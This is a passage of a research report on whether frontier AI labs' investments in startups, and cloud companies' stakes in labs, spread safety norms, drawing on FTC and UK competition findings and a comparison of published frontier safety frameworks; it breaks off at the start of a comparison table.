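# Does investment by frontier labs in AI startups affect how safety norms spread?

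## What are these deals, and how could they spread a safety norm?

A frontier lab is a company that trains leading general-purpose AI models. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and large technology companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. These companies buy shares in AI startups and offer free or discounted use of their models, and the richest of them have bought large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. When an operating company rather than a financial firm invests in startups, the investment is called corporate venture capital. The investor usually wants something besides a financial return, such as a customer or an early look at a technology.

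It is an open question whether a lab's investment in a startup helps spread safety norms. A safety norm is a practice that companies in a field come to expect of one another, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Some norms are written down. A usage policy is the set of rules a model's supplier imposes on its customers, and a frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan that ties named levels of dangerous capability to tests and safeguards. Other norms require an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. No published study appears to isolate the effect of a lab's investment on any of these norms. The evidence is indirect and differs a good deal between kinds of deal.

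### Five kinds of deal

The best-known example of **a lab's own fund** is the OpenAI Startup Fund. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI Startup Fund*, it began at the end of 2021 with $175 million, with Microsoft among the investors, and its gross assets later passed $325 million. Its holdings include Harvey, which sells software to lawyers, the coding tool Cursor, and Ambience Healthcare, whose software writes up medical visits. Calling it OpenAI's own fund is somewhat imprecise, though, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at first held legal control of it, an arrangement OpenAI described as temporary. Control then passed to Ian Hathaway, who had co-managed the fund since 2021 and led its accelerator, a program that supports very young companies. VCPost's *OpenAI Startup Fund Secures Additional $5 Million in Latest Funding Round* (2024) described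 the fund as "related to but technically separate from OpenAI", and it was still taking in outside money that year.

A second fund may differ from the first in whose money it invests. The Information reported that OpenAI was preparing to raise a far larger fund and wanted an established venture capitalist to run it. In September 2026, The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026), a weekly roundup on a small trade site, put the new fund at $400 million, all from OpenAI's own balance sheet. This is a weak source, but if it is right, OpenAI is now investing its own money, whereas the first fund invested other people's money under OpenAI's name. Startups in the second fund would then be backed directly by the lab.

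Anthropic runs the Anthology Fund jointly with Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that also holds shares in Anthropic. The fund opened in July 2024 with $100 million to invest. One of its early investments was in Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. In Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), a Menlo partner described taking a seat on Goodfire's board. So in at least this case, the venture firm does the board work rather than the lab, which matters for any theory in which the lab's advice changes how a startup behaves.

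In April 2025 Anthropic joined a $50 million funding round in Goodfire led by Menlo, which called this Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Menlo did not say how much of the $50 million came from Anthropic.

**A cloud company's investment in a lab.** Cloud companies rent out computing power, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both cloud companies and frontier labs. These investments are much larger. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* announced $110 billion of new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon, and a commercial partnership between the two companies. Amazon paid $15 billion at first and promised the remaining $35 billion if OpenAI met certain milestones. 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese account that draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon had paid the full amount by August although OpenAI had met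 neither milestone. It had not gone public or achieved a major technical breakthrough.

**Credits** are prepaid use of a cloud service or an AI model, which the supplier gives away, discounts, or trades for equity. They can be small. Startups that joined the Anthology Fund at its 2024 launch each received $25,000 in credits for Anthropic's models. OpenAI has since offered startups tokens, the units in which it bills for its models, in return for equity. The largest credit deals overlap with the previous kind of deal. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) described Microsoft's original arrangement with OpenAI as a trade of computing power for a share of profits.

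A "backed startup" is a younger company in which a frontier lab, or a fund the lab runs or co-runs, holds a stake. The term excludes startups that take free credits but give up no shares, since they are customers receiving a discount.

### Who owns whom in late 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Until the listing, the size of its investors' stakes had been guesswork. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, cites the final prospectus as showing stakes of 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google. Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into shares, raising its stake to 23.6%. Chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of stock at the offering price in a private sale alongside the listing. Google and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to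 hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), and Microsoft was among the other buyers.

OpenAI has not published such exact figures, and those available come from several sources. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had invested $64.6 billion for a stake of about 13% by November 2026, according to 新浪网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese report on the group's results. Microsoft's share is less certain. It held 27% after OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, and Siegler estimated in March that the new round would cut this to about 23%. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that OpenAI has since raised a further $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A sale of that size reduces any existing stake by less than a hundredth of its size, so the figures in the table barely change.

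| Investor | Stake in OpenAI | Stake in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 23% (Siegler, March estimate) | about 1.3% (Siegler, March estimate, before the listing) |
| SoftBank | about 13% (新浪网, November) | – |
| Amazon | about 5% (张, August) | 14.6% (Lichtenberg, November) |
| Nvidia | about 4% (Siegler, March estimate) | about 2.6% (Siegler, March estimate, before the listing) |
| Google | – | 13.4% (Lichtenberg, November) |

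Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both companies. Siegler reads these stakes as hedges that a technology company buys when it doubts its own AI work or fears a competitor's deal.

A large stake does not always come with a vote. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic belong to a class without voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes the holders of that class as "primarily strategic business partners". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. A single share held by the co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Amazon and Google therefore cannot vote on safety practices at a shareholders' meeting, and any influence they have must come through contracts or through Anthropic's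 need for what they sell.

### What counts as adopting a norm

A startup can adopt a norm at three levels, and evidence about one of them is poor evidence about the next.

A **written policy** is the easiest form of safety norm to copy and study. A founder can copy a usage policy in an afternoon, and a researcher can find it on the company's website just as quickly, so most of the available evidence concerns documents. **Practice**, such as running the tests a policy promises before each release, is harder to observe. Outsiders can learn whether a startup ran those tests only from published results, an independent evaluator, or a lawsuit that makes the records public.

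A company may also **follow the norm when doing so hurts its business**, for example by delaying a launch after a bad test result or turning away a customer whose plans break the rules. Public records contain few such cases. If a company has never faced this choice, we can't tell from its documents whether it is careful or merely lucky.

Even a lab known for its safety work can be reluctant to discuss that cost. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" and trying to sound as much as possible like a normal company. This is one critic's judgment of how Anthropic presents itself to investors, and it doesn't show what the company would do when a safeguard conflicts with a sale.

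### How a deal could spread a norm

The most direct way is through **contract terms**. An investor can make its funding depend on a condition, and there is good evidence that investors in AI labs do this for commercial ends. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported from the contracts in Anthropic's filing that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it nearly exclusive rights over OpenAI's cloud business. According to 张, Microsoft considered legal action over OpenAI's partnership with Amazon, and Amazon agreed to pay its full $50 billion only after OpenAI and Microsoft had renegotiated in April. Terms like these constrain even very large labs. An investor could also tie a payment to a safety test or a review by an independent evaluator, though these examples don't show that any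 investor has wanted to.

**Conditions of model access** reach many more companies. A startup that builds its product on a lab's model has to accept the lab's usage policy, and the lab can cut off a customer that breaks it. The policy binds the startup because it is a customer, so it applies in the same way to competitors the lab hasn't invested in.

**Advice and staff** work more slowly. A fund's partners sit on boards and its accelerator teaches founders how to run a company, so they could pass on habits such as testing before release along with advice on hiring and pricing. People also carry habits from job to job. According to Menlo, Goodfire's team included a co-founder of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside a model, and one of the two researchers who started OpenAI's equivalent. They had learned their methods at frontier labs before Anthropic invested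 in Goodfire, so staff who change jobs can spread a norm without an investment.

Finally, a startup may respond to the **expectations of later funders**. Most startups plan to raise money again, and a founder who thinks the next investor will ask about safety has a reason to prepare an answer. Goodfire was the first company to go from the Anthology Fund's early money to a full later round, and Anthropic joined that round too. If a lab regularly joins later rounds, startups in its fund will try to guess what it wants to see, and they may guess growth. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic toned down its talk of danger for the stock market, a founder who follows the example of Anthropic's filing could reasonably conclude that funders prefer to hear less about danger.

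### How a deal could weaken one

**Dependence** is the best documented of the risks, at least for the labs. Anthropic has committed to spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". In 2023 Anthropic earned 11% of its revenue through the cloud companies' marketplaces, and between January and September 2026 that share was about 44%. Lichtenberg, who took these figures from the prospectus, also quoted Anthropic's warning that its partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition agency, said the investment stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

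This could affect safety. If Anthropic held back a model that Amazon and Google were waiting to resell, it would disappoint two companies that supply its computing power and that, together with Microsoft, run the marketplaces where almost half its sales are made. This potential pressure is an inference from the size of the commitments, not a reported case of either company pressing Anthropic to drop a safeguard. The same dependence could also support a safety norm if the cloud company were more cautious than the lab.

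**Pressure for growth** comes from terms like Google's revenue targets. A safeguard that delays a product by a quarter normally costs the company a quarter's sales, and if its funding depends on revenue, it can lose that funding too. Waiting is also harder for a company that has committed to pay for computing power whether or not it uses it. Small startups face pressure to grow from any investor, but a lab that sells them the model has an additional interest because it earns more as their usage rises.

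These investments could lead to a **loss of independent critics** across the field. Some startups exist to examine the large labs' models, and they may be less independent when those labs own part of them. Anthropic, for example, has a stake in Goodfire. Cross-ownership among the largest companies raises a milder version of this worry, since they have the staff and computing power to check one another's claims. Lichtenberg reported that Amazon's private investments gained $62.9 billion between January and September 2026, mostly from its Anthropic stake. An Amazon researcher who found a serious flaw in Claude would therefore be publishing bad news about one of the company's most valuable assets.

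### The comparison the question needs

Labs do not choose startups at random. They may pick startups that were already careful, in which case some or all of the difference between backed and other startups is not caused by the investment. This problem is called **selection**. Suppose 60 of 100 backed startups have a safety policy, compared with 30 of 100 others. If 50 of the backed startups would have written a policy anyway, because of who founded them or what they sell, then the investment accounts for 10 points of the 30-point gap and the choice of startups accounts for the other 20.

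Goodfire was already working on safety when Anthropic invested in it, and that work was the reason for the investment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company believes Goodfire's kind of research is "among the best bets" for making AI systems understandable. Counting Goodfire as a startup that took up safety under a lab's influence would mistake selection for influence. Selection can also hide an effect. A fund that favors fast-growing companies with little patience for process might make them somewhat more careful and still have a portfolio that looks worse than average on safety.

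The useful comparison is therefore between a backed startup and a similar one that buys the same model without the investor's money. For Ambience Healthcare, that would be another company of about the same age and size that sells medical note-taking software to hospitals and runs on the same OpenAI model. The companies need to sell similar products because hospitals make their own demands, whoever owns the supplier. They need to use the same model so that both work under the same usage policy, which then can't explain a difference in their behavior. Any remaining difference could come from the investment contract, the investor's advice or the prospect of more money.

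A lab's investment, or a large grant of credits, may however be the reason a startup chose that lab's model. In that case the deal did affect which rules the startup has to follow, and comparing only startups that use the same model will leave out that effect. To measure the full effect, one would also need to know which supplier the startup would otherwise have used and how much the two suppliers' rules differ.

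For the cloud companies' investments in labs, it is hard to find even a roughly similar lab without the same investors. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a practice the two labs share could have come from any of the three investors or from none. We can still compare each company with its own past. A safety framework that a lab published a year before a deal is unlikely to be a result of the deal, while one published a year after might be, provided that labs without a new investor were not publishing the same thing at the same time.

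## What rights do investors get, and do any concern safety?

The best public evidence about these contracts comes from a competition inquiry. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their partnership agreements and the internal documents behind them. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency question companies for a general study without pursuing a particular violation. *Lina Khan takes on AI with FTC inquiry into Microsoft's OpenAI partnership* (O'Brien, 2024) quotes Khan, then the FTC's chair, as asking whether the ties let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access".

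A year later, FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which covers Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate deals with Anthropic. The companies supplied evidence through September 2024. According to public reports that staff collected, by the time of publication Microsoft had invested about $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

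### What the cloud companies received

The investors received equity or a claim on profits, along with a share of revenue. The labs also promised to spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud, an arrangement the staff called "circular spending". One cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. One company also reasoned that it could rent the same computing equipment to somebody else if its partner ran out of money.

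At least one partnership allowed the cloud company's executives to consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. An investor also had the right to give input on a subject that the FTC redacted. FTC staff cautioned that these rights differed in how often investors used them and how much they could affect a lab's daily work.

Exclusivity terms constrained labs more firmly. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019, and more than one contract limited what a lab could offer to other cloud companies.

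Investors also gained information about their partners' finances and technology. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue figures. Others had access to the models, their specifications, and the processes for developing, testing and deploying them. At least one partnership let the two companies place engineers in each other's teams, where they could spend most of their working time. One respondent called these embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property.

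An investor's engineer who works inside a lab's team can learn how that team tests a model before release and bring the practice back to their own company. In these deals, the norm would then spread from the lab to its investor, the reverse of the direction usually assumed. But the documents describe other aims for the exchanges. One company wanted its senior engineers to help make models run faster, improve their training and study new designs. Another hoped to learn the "art" of refining models so that it could "build, operate, and secure" applications. The second company's aims included security, but the FTC staff gave no example of a company adopting its partner's safety tests.

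### No published right over safety

None of the investor rights in the published study concerns safety or usage policy. The study describes no investor who can require a safety test, stop a release because of a bad result, choose an independent evaluator or change the rules for a lab's customers.

Safety comes up once in the account of the investors' rights, in connection with Microsoft's observer seat on OpenAI's board. After Microsoft gave up the seat in 2024, an OpenAI spokesperson promised regular meetings with stakeholders to "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security", but this promise gave Microsoft no enforceable right.

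One cloud company came closest to seeking a say over usage policy. In its negotiations, it wanted its cloud to match the lab's own service in several respects, including "terms of service", which often contain rules about acceptable use. But it was asking for terms as good as those the lab gave its own customers, not for the right to write them.

The staff were well placed to find a safety clause if one existed. They asked for every agreement, including schedules and side letters, and then asked how much influence each investor had over decisions to launch, develop or discontinue products. But their questions never mention safety, and because they were studying competition, they had little reason to describe a clause that didn't affect it. A safety clause could also be in a redacted passage, since one redaction covers the subject on which an investor had a right to give input. The evidence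 suggests that safety was not a prominent part of these deals, but it doesn't show that the contracts never mention it.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, asked whether companies pass on rules about AI to one another through such contracts. She noted that some of these firms had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop or deploy AI, and suggested that agreements between businesses might turn such commitments into contract terms or design requirements. She worried that this would restrict free speech, though a supporter of safety norms might hope for much the same mechanism. She raised it as a subject for future study, without evidence that any contract worked this way.

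All five commissioners voted to publish the study, but two dissented from its fifth section, on what the partnerships might lead to. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Holyoak joined, called that section speculation and told readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He argued that three deals and less than a year of work could not support broad conclusions about the industry. Their objection does not extend to the study's account of the contract terms, and Ferguson, who has since become the agency's chairman, praised the staff for bringing new information to light.

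The study describes three of the largest deals in the industry, so it may be a poor guide to a lab's $1 million stake in a new company. FTC staff also left open the effect of cloud credits, listing it in an accompanying blog post among the questions for later work. It is unclear whether that work will happen. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's analysis, called the study's significance uncertain because the Trump administration's emphasis on AI innovation appeared to be changing the agency's priorities.

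### The clause that tied a model's release to a partner's cloud

One commercial term, a parity clause, could affect safety without mentioning it. According to the FTC, which did not name the companies, the contract in at least one partnership effectively required the lab to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly. The lab could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud, or attract customers to its own service by reserving a substantially better model for it.

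One investor, a cloud company, wrote that its "core ask" was for models and updates to reach its cloud and the lab's own service at the same time. It also sought parity in features, prices and marketing.

The parity clause could hinder a cautious launch. Suppose a lab wants to offer a new model only through its own service for the first four weeks, because its staff can watch how people use the model there and turn off a feature that people abuse. The clause rules this out. The lab can either launch in both places on the first day, which exposes more people to the model before staff have seen how it is used, or wait until the partner is ready, which delays the launch but leaves more time for testing. A small trial with invited customers might still be possible, depending on how the contract defines a release.

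The clause allows the lab to withhold any model, such as one that fails a test, as long as it withholds it everywhere. But if a model seems safe enough for one kind of customer or monitoring and not for another, the clause prevents the lab from releasing it only where it seems safe. The clause also makes caution more expensive, because a lab that withholds a model from the cloud must give up its own sales of that model too.

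Parity may sometimes help safety. If it covers updates, a lab that fixes a safeguard on its own service must offer the fixed version to the cloud's customers at the same time. Without that requirement, the lab could easily leave them on an older version. All of this follows from the clause's terms, not from any known release decision. FTC staff treated parity as a competition issue and gave no example of it changing a launch.

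### A deal with explicit conditions

Microsoft's investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, shows that an investor can attach rules of conduct to a stake. Microsoft announced the $1.5 billion deal in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed a binding contract, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, in which both committed to follow American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. They drew it up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments.

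The conditions mostly concerned who could access the technology. Reuters reported in May 2024 that G42 would have to verify its customers' identities, and that the agreement barred Chinese firms from using the technology to train AI models. Microsoft can enforce the agreement against G42 by seeking financial penalties through arbitration in London, according to the same report. The American government has separate leverage through its export controls on advanced chips.

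The G42 deal shows that a frontier lab can make a company it invests in accept rules about customers and security, backed by penalties. Washington's concern about China prompted the rules, and G42 needed American technology badly enough to accept them. Neither condition holds for an ordinary software startup, so the deal is weak evidence that a lab would demand tests for dangerous abilities on its own initiative.

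### How the UK decides whether an investor has influence

An investor that wants a say over safety has to consider how competition authorities will view the deal. Merger law lets them examine deals that give one company influence over another, even through a small stake. The more an investor dictates, the stronger the case that it has such influence.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, has published more detail on this problem than most regulators. British law recognizes three levels of control. The lowest is "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy in a way that matters. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy in practice, and the highest is a legal controlling interest. The law firm Macfarlanes explained that a deal can also qualify for review when an existing investor moves up from one level to the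 next.

"Policy" here means how a company behaves in the marketplace, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial goals. This can include a decision to delay a product. The authority looks first at votes and board seats, but it also looks at contracts. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) describes how a contract for computing power could give a supplier influence over a lab. The contract might limit the lab's commercial freedom, require the supplier's consent for particular steps, or make the lab dependent on the supplier, for instance through an exclusive arrangement.

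The authority found that Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral, a French lab. Microsoft had put €15 million into bonds that would convert to less than 1% of the company, and it got no board seat or special veto. Mistral got most of its computing power elsewhere and could sell its models through other cloud providers.

It reached varied results in its other AI cases:

| Deal | Decision | Finding about influence | Outcome |
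|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence | Outside merger review |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Microsoft had acquired a business by hiring its team and licensing its technology | Reviewed and cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No conclusion, because Anthropic did not meet the tests of size | Outside merger review |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Outside merger review |
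| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | A high level of material influence, but not control | Outside merger review |

In its deal with Inflection, by contrast, Microsoft hired most of the startup's staff, including its chief executive, and licensed its technology. The authority decided that a team and its know-how could count as an enterprise that another company acquires, but it cleared the deal because it did not expect a significant loss of competition. Microsoft did not need a clause about the team's safety practices because the team now worked for Microsoft.

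The UK competition authority cleared Amazon's partnership with Anthropic because it was too small to qualify for review. A deal qualifies only if the target's UK sales exceed a threshold, then £70 million, or if the two companies together account for at least a quarter of the supply of some good or service. The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic* quotes a statement in which the authority explained that neither test was met and that it therefore "did not need to reach a conclusion on material influence".

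The ruling on Google's stake in Anthropic is the most useful one for anyone who wants to write a safety clause. Google held non-voting shares and had no right to a board seat, but it had a right to consult Anthropic's management and advise it on significant business issues. In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA accepted that such rights could in principle give an investor influence. It thought this unlikely here because other investors had the same or similar rights and did not necessarily want the same things as Google. The companies were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters, and no agreement required Google's consent to a course of action.

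Google's consultation right was in a side letter that the companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA, which had access to company documents, learned of it only in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon. Public announcements are therefore a poor guide to what investors have asked for.

### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The OpenAI case came closest to a finding of control. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) found that Microsoft had held material influence since its first investment in 2019, which Microsoft acknowledged. Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI's management. Its influence came from being OpenAI's largest funder and supplier of computing power, and from its rights over OpenAI's technology. Many details are redacted, but the CMA found that Microsoft used its position to bring OpenAI's plans into line with its own commercial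 goals.

OpenAI argued at first that Microsoft had neither influence nor control over it, because OpenAI alone decided which models to build and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. It could not have made that argument in the same form if Microsoft had held a contractual right to insist on a minimum level of safety spending. This is an actual example of the conflict between safety influence and competition law. OpenAI later described Microsoft's power over it in much stronger terms, so its first account was at best incomplete.

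Microsoft's observer seat at OpenAI shows a similar pressure. In December 2023 Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership. Reuters reported at the time that the aim was to stave off antitrust scrutiny. The CMA later cited the loss of the seat as one reason for thinking that Microsoft's influence had limits. An observer might have heard the nonprofit's directors discuss safety problems before a release, but there is no public record of Microsoft using the seat for that purpose, so giving it up did not remove a known safeguard.

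An investor can also have influence without a board seat, however. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had less than an hour's notice. Within days it offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. The authority concluded that Altman might not have returned as chief executive without this support, although most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to leave. The board was responsible for putting OpenAI's mission, to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, ahead of profit. Most of its members lost their seats. Microsoft did not cause the dispute or decide its outcome alone, but its offer helped reverse the board's decision, and no contract term was involved.

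By the time of the ruling, OpenAI depended less on Microsoft because it had raised money from new investors and Microsoft had agreed in January 2025 to loosen its exclusive hold on OpenAI's supply of computing power. The authority therefore found that Microsoft had not moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that some critics thought government pressure on regulators to support economic growth may have influenced the decision. The European Commission had also looked at the partnership, and Fortune (2024) reported that the partnership was set to avoid a formal investigation because it fell short of a takeover.

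### Could an investor ask for safety without gaining control?

Legal caution might explain why safety terms are hard to find. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* criticized the British test for dependency as so vague that it could cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer. Lawyers who can't tell what the test covers may advise their clients to ask for fewer rights. Civil-society groups viewed this caution less sympathetically. In a submission that Article 19 (2024) published, they told the authority that large technology companies had "carefully structured deals to avoid scrutiny".

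But the companies took legal risks to get commercial terms. Microsoft sought exclusivity and rights over OpenAI's technology, and the authority counted both as sources of influence. At least one cloud company obtained a parity clause that limited when its partner could release a model. These terms raise at least as many problems under competition law as a promise to run safety tests would. If fear of regulators were the main reason for the lack of safety clauses, the companies should have avoided the commercial clauses too. A simpler explanation is that the investors cared more about cloud sales and access to technology, or trusted the labs to manage safety themselves. No company has said publicly that it dropped a safety demand because of merger law.

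The law is also less restrictive than the dilemma suggests. A finding of material influence allows the authority to examine a deal if the size tests are met and the time limit, normally four months, has not passed. It does not imply wrongdoing, and the authority could object only if it then found a likely loss of competition. Investments in small startups will often fall below the size tests. Microsoft already had material influence over OpenAI, so a safety clause would have created a new legal problem only if it helped raise that influence to control.

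The British decisions did not consider a safety clause, but their reasoning gives some idea of how different versions would fare. A veto over releases is the riskiest. The authority has described a contractual right to veto a company's policies as an example of influence short of control. Google had no such right at Anthropic, and having one could have changed the outcome. A veto would be especially hard for Google to defend because it sells competing models and could use a safety concern as a pretext to delay Claude.

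A right to information is much safer. A lab could promise to show its investors the results of its dangerous-capability tests a month before each release and to listen to their comments. This resembles the consultation right that the authority accepted in Google's case, particularly if every large investor receives the same results. Investors could not stop a release, but a lab might hesitate to launch a model that had failed the tests if several shareholders had seen the results.

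A third version would bind the lab to **rules it has already published**. The contract could require an independent evaluator to confirm, before each release, that the lab had run the tests in its own frontier safety framework. If the lab hadn't, the evaluator would publish that fact. The investor would make no decisions under the clause, so it could not use it to favor its own products. The clause could make it harder for the lab to abandon an existing norm when a competitor was about to launch, provided the contract also stopped the lab from quietly weakening its framework, but it would not bring a new norm to the lab.

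The legal risk of a safety clause depends as much on the penalty as on the rule. A clause that lets an investor withhold the next billion dollars after a missed test would put pressure on the lab, but it would also create the financial dependence that the authority looks for. Its guidance gives the example of a lender who has material influence because it threatens to withdraw a loan unless the company follows a certain policy. Fixed damages, or a penalty set by a neutral arbitrator, would give the investor less room to bargain. A safety clause can therefore probably be written without conferring control, but the versions with the least legal risk also put the least pressure on the lab.

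The British government has consulted on narrowing the tests for merger review, which could give investors more freedom to ask for safety terms. In its response, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb proposed that an investor should need at least 25% of the shares or votes before the authority could find material influence. Amazon's and Google's current stakes in Anthropic are both well below that level. Under such a rule, either company could ask for stronger safety terms without those terms alone bringing the deal under review. The same would apply to stronger commercial terms, and the record so far suggests that either company would ask for those first.

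## Did cloud companies and the labs they funded adopt each other's safety rules?

An investor and the lab it funds can copy each other's safety rules even if no contract requires it. Frontier safety frameworks are a good place to look for such copying, because companies publish them and the publication dates show which came first.

### What a framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. A company that writes a framework first names a few areas in which its models could cause severe harm. In each area it sets a threshold, a level of ability at which its ordinary safeguards would no longer be enough. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

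The company then tests its models against these thresholds, usually during training and again before release. Testers should try to find everything a model can do, for example by giving it extra tools, because a careless test can miss dangerous abilities. If a model crosses a threshold, the company has to make it harder to misuse and guard its weights more closely. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

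Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025. In case safeguards prove inadequate, nine of them set conditions for holding back a release and eight set conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### Six frameworks in one month

The table covers ten of those companies and Mistral. An "earlier adopter" is a company that had already published a framework. The last column shows how many of nine common elements, such as thresholds and rules on when to test, METR found in each framework.

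| Company | First framework | Investment link to an earlier adopter | Elements out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | None possible, as it was first | 9 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | No | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Yes, Google held shares in Anthropic | 9 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes, it had invested in OpenAI | 9 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes, it had invested in Anthropic | 8 |
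| Meta | February 2025 | No | 9 |
| Cohere | February 2025 | No | 4 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | No | 6 |
| G42 | February 2025 | Indirect, as its investor Microsoft published in the same month | 9 |
| Nvidia | By December 2025 | Yes, it had invested in OpenAI | 5 |
| Mistral | None on METR's list | Yes, a small one, as Microsoft held its convertible bonds | – |

Six companies published their safety frameworks in February 2025 to meet a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They aimed to publish their frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025 (AWSInsider, 2024). Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed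 policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

Companies without an investment link also met the deadline. Meta, the Canadian lab Cohere and Elon Musk's company xAI had no stake in an earlier adopter, and they published their frameworks in the same month as the investors Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) traces its "genesis" to the commitments made at the Seoul summit, and Amazon presents its framework as consistent with them.

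A financial tie did not guarantee that a company would publish a framework either. Mistral and Inflection both had deals with Microsoft, but METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes them among the companies that signed the commitments but had not published a framework.

Government pressure may also have helped produce the earliest frameworks. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked companies to publish their safety policies, hoping this would help them share good practices. In its reply, Microsoft (2023) mentioned that OpenAI was already working on a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". OpenAI published its framework the following month.

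The sample of eleven companies is too small to measure a modest effect of investment. The four companies with a direct link to an earlier adopter (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia) average 7.75 of METR's nine elements, and the four later adopters without one (OpenAI, Meta, Cohere and xAI) average 7. But without Cohere, the second group's average rises to 8, which is higher than the first group's. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are also among the richest companies in the world, so they could afford thorough frameworks whether or not they had invested in a lab. The sample does show that a link is neither necessary nor sufficient for publishing a framework, since Meta published one without a link and Mistral had a link but didn't publish one.

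Counting elements also doesn't measure their quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and gave Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% and the median company 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%. These practices are public and any company could copy them, but the typical company has adopted only a fraction of them.

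### Comparing the texts

A company may publish a framework because of a deadline and still take the content from its partner, so timing can't rule out borrowing. If Amazon and Microsoft borrowed from their partners, Amazon's framework should resemble Anthropic's more than it resembles other companies', and Microsoft's should likewise resemble OpenAI's. The table compares the two pairs, using the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which has since been revised again.

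| | Anthropic (2025) | Amazon (2025) | OpenAI (December 2023) | Microsoft (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
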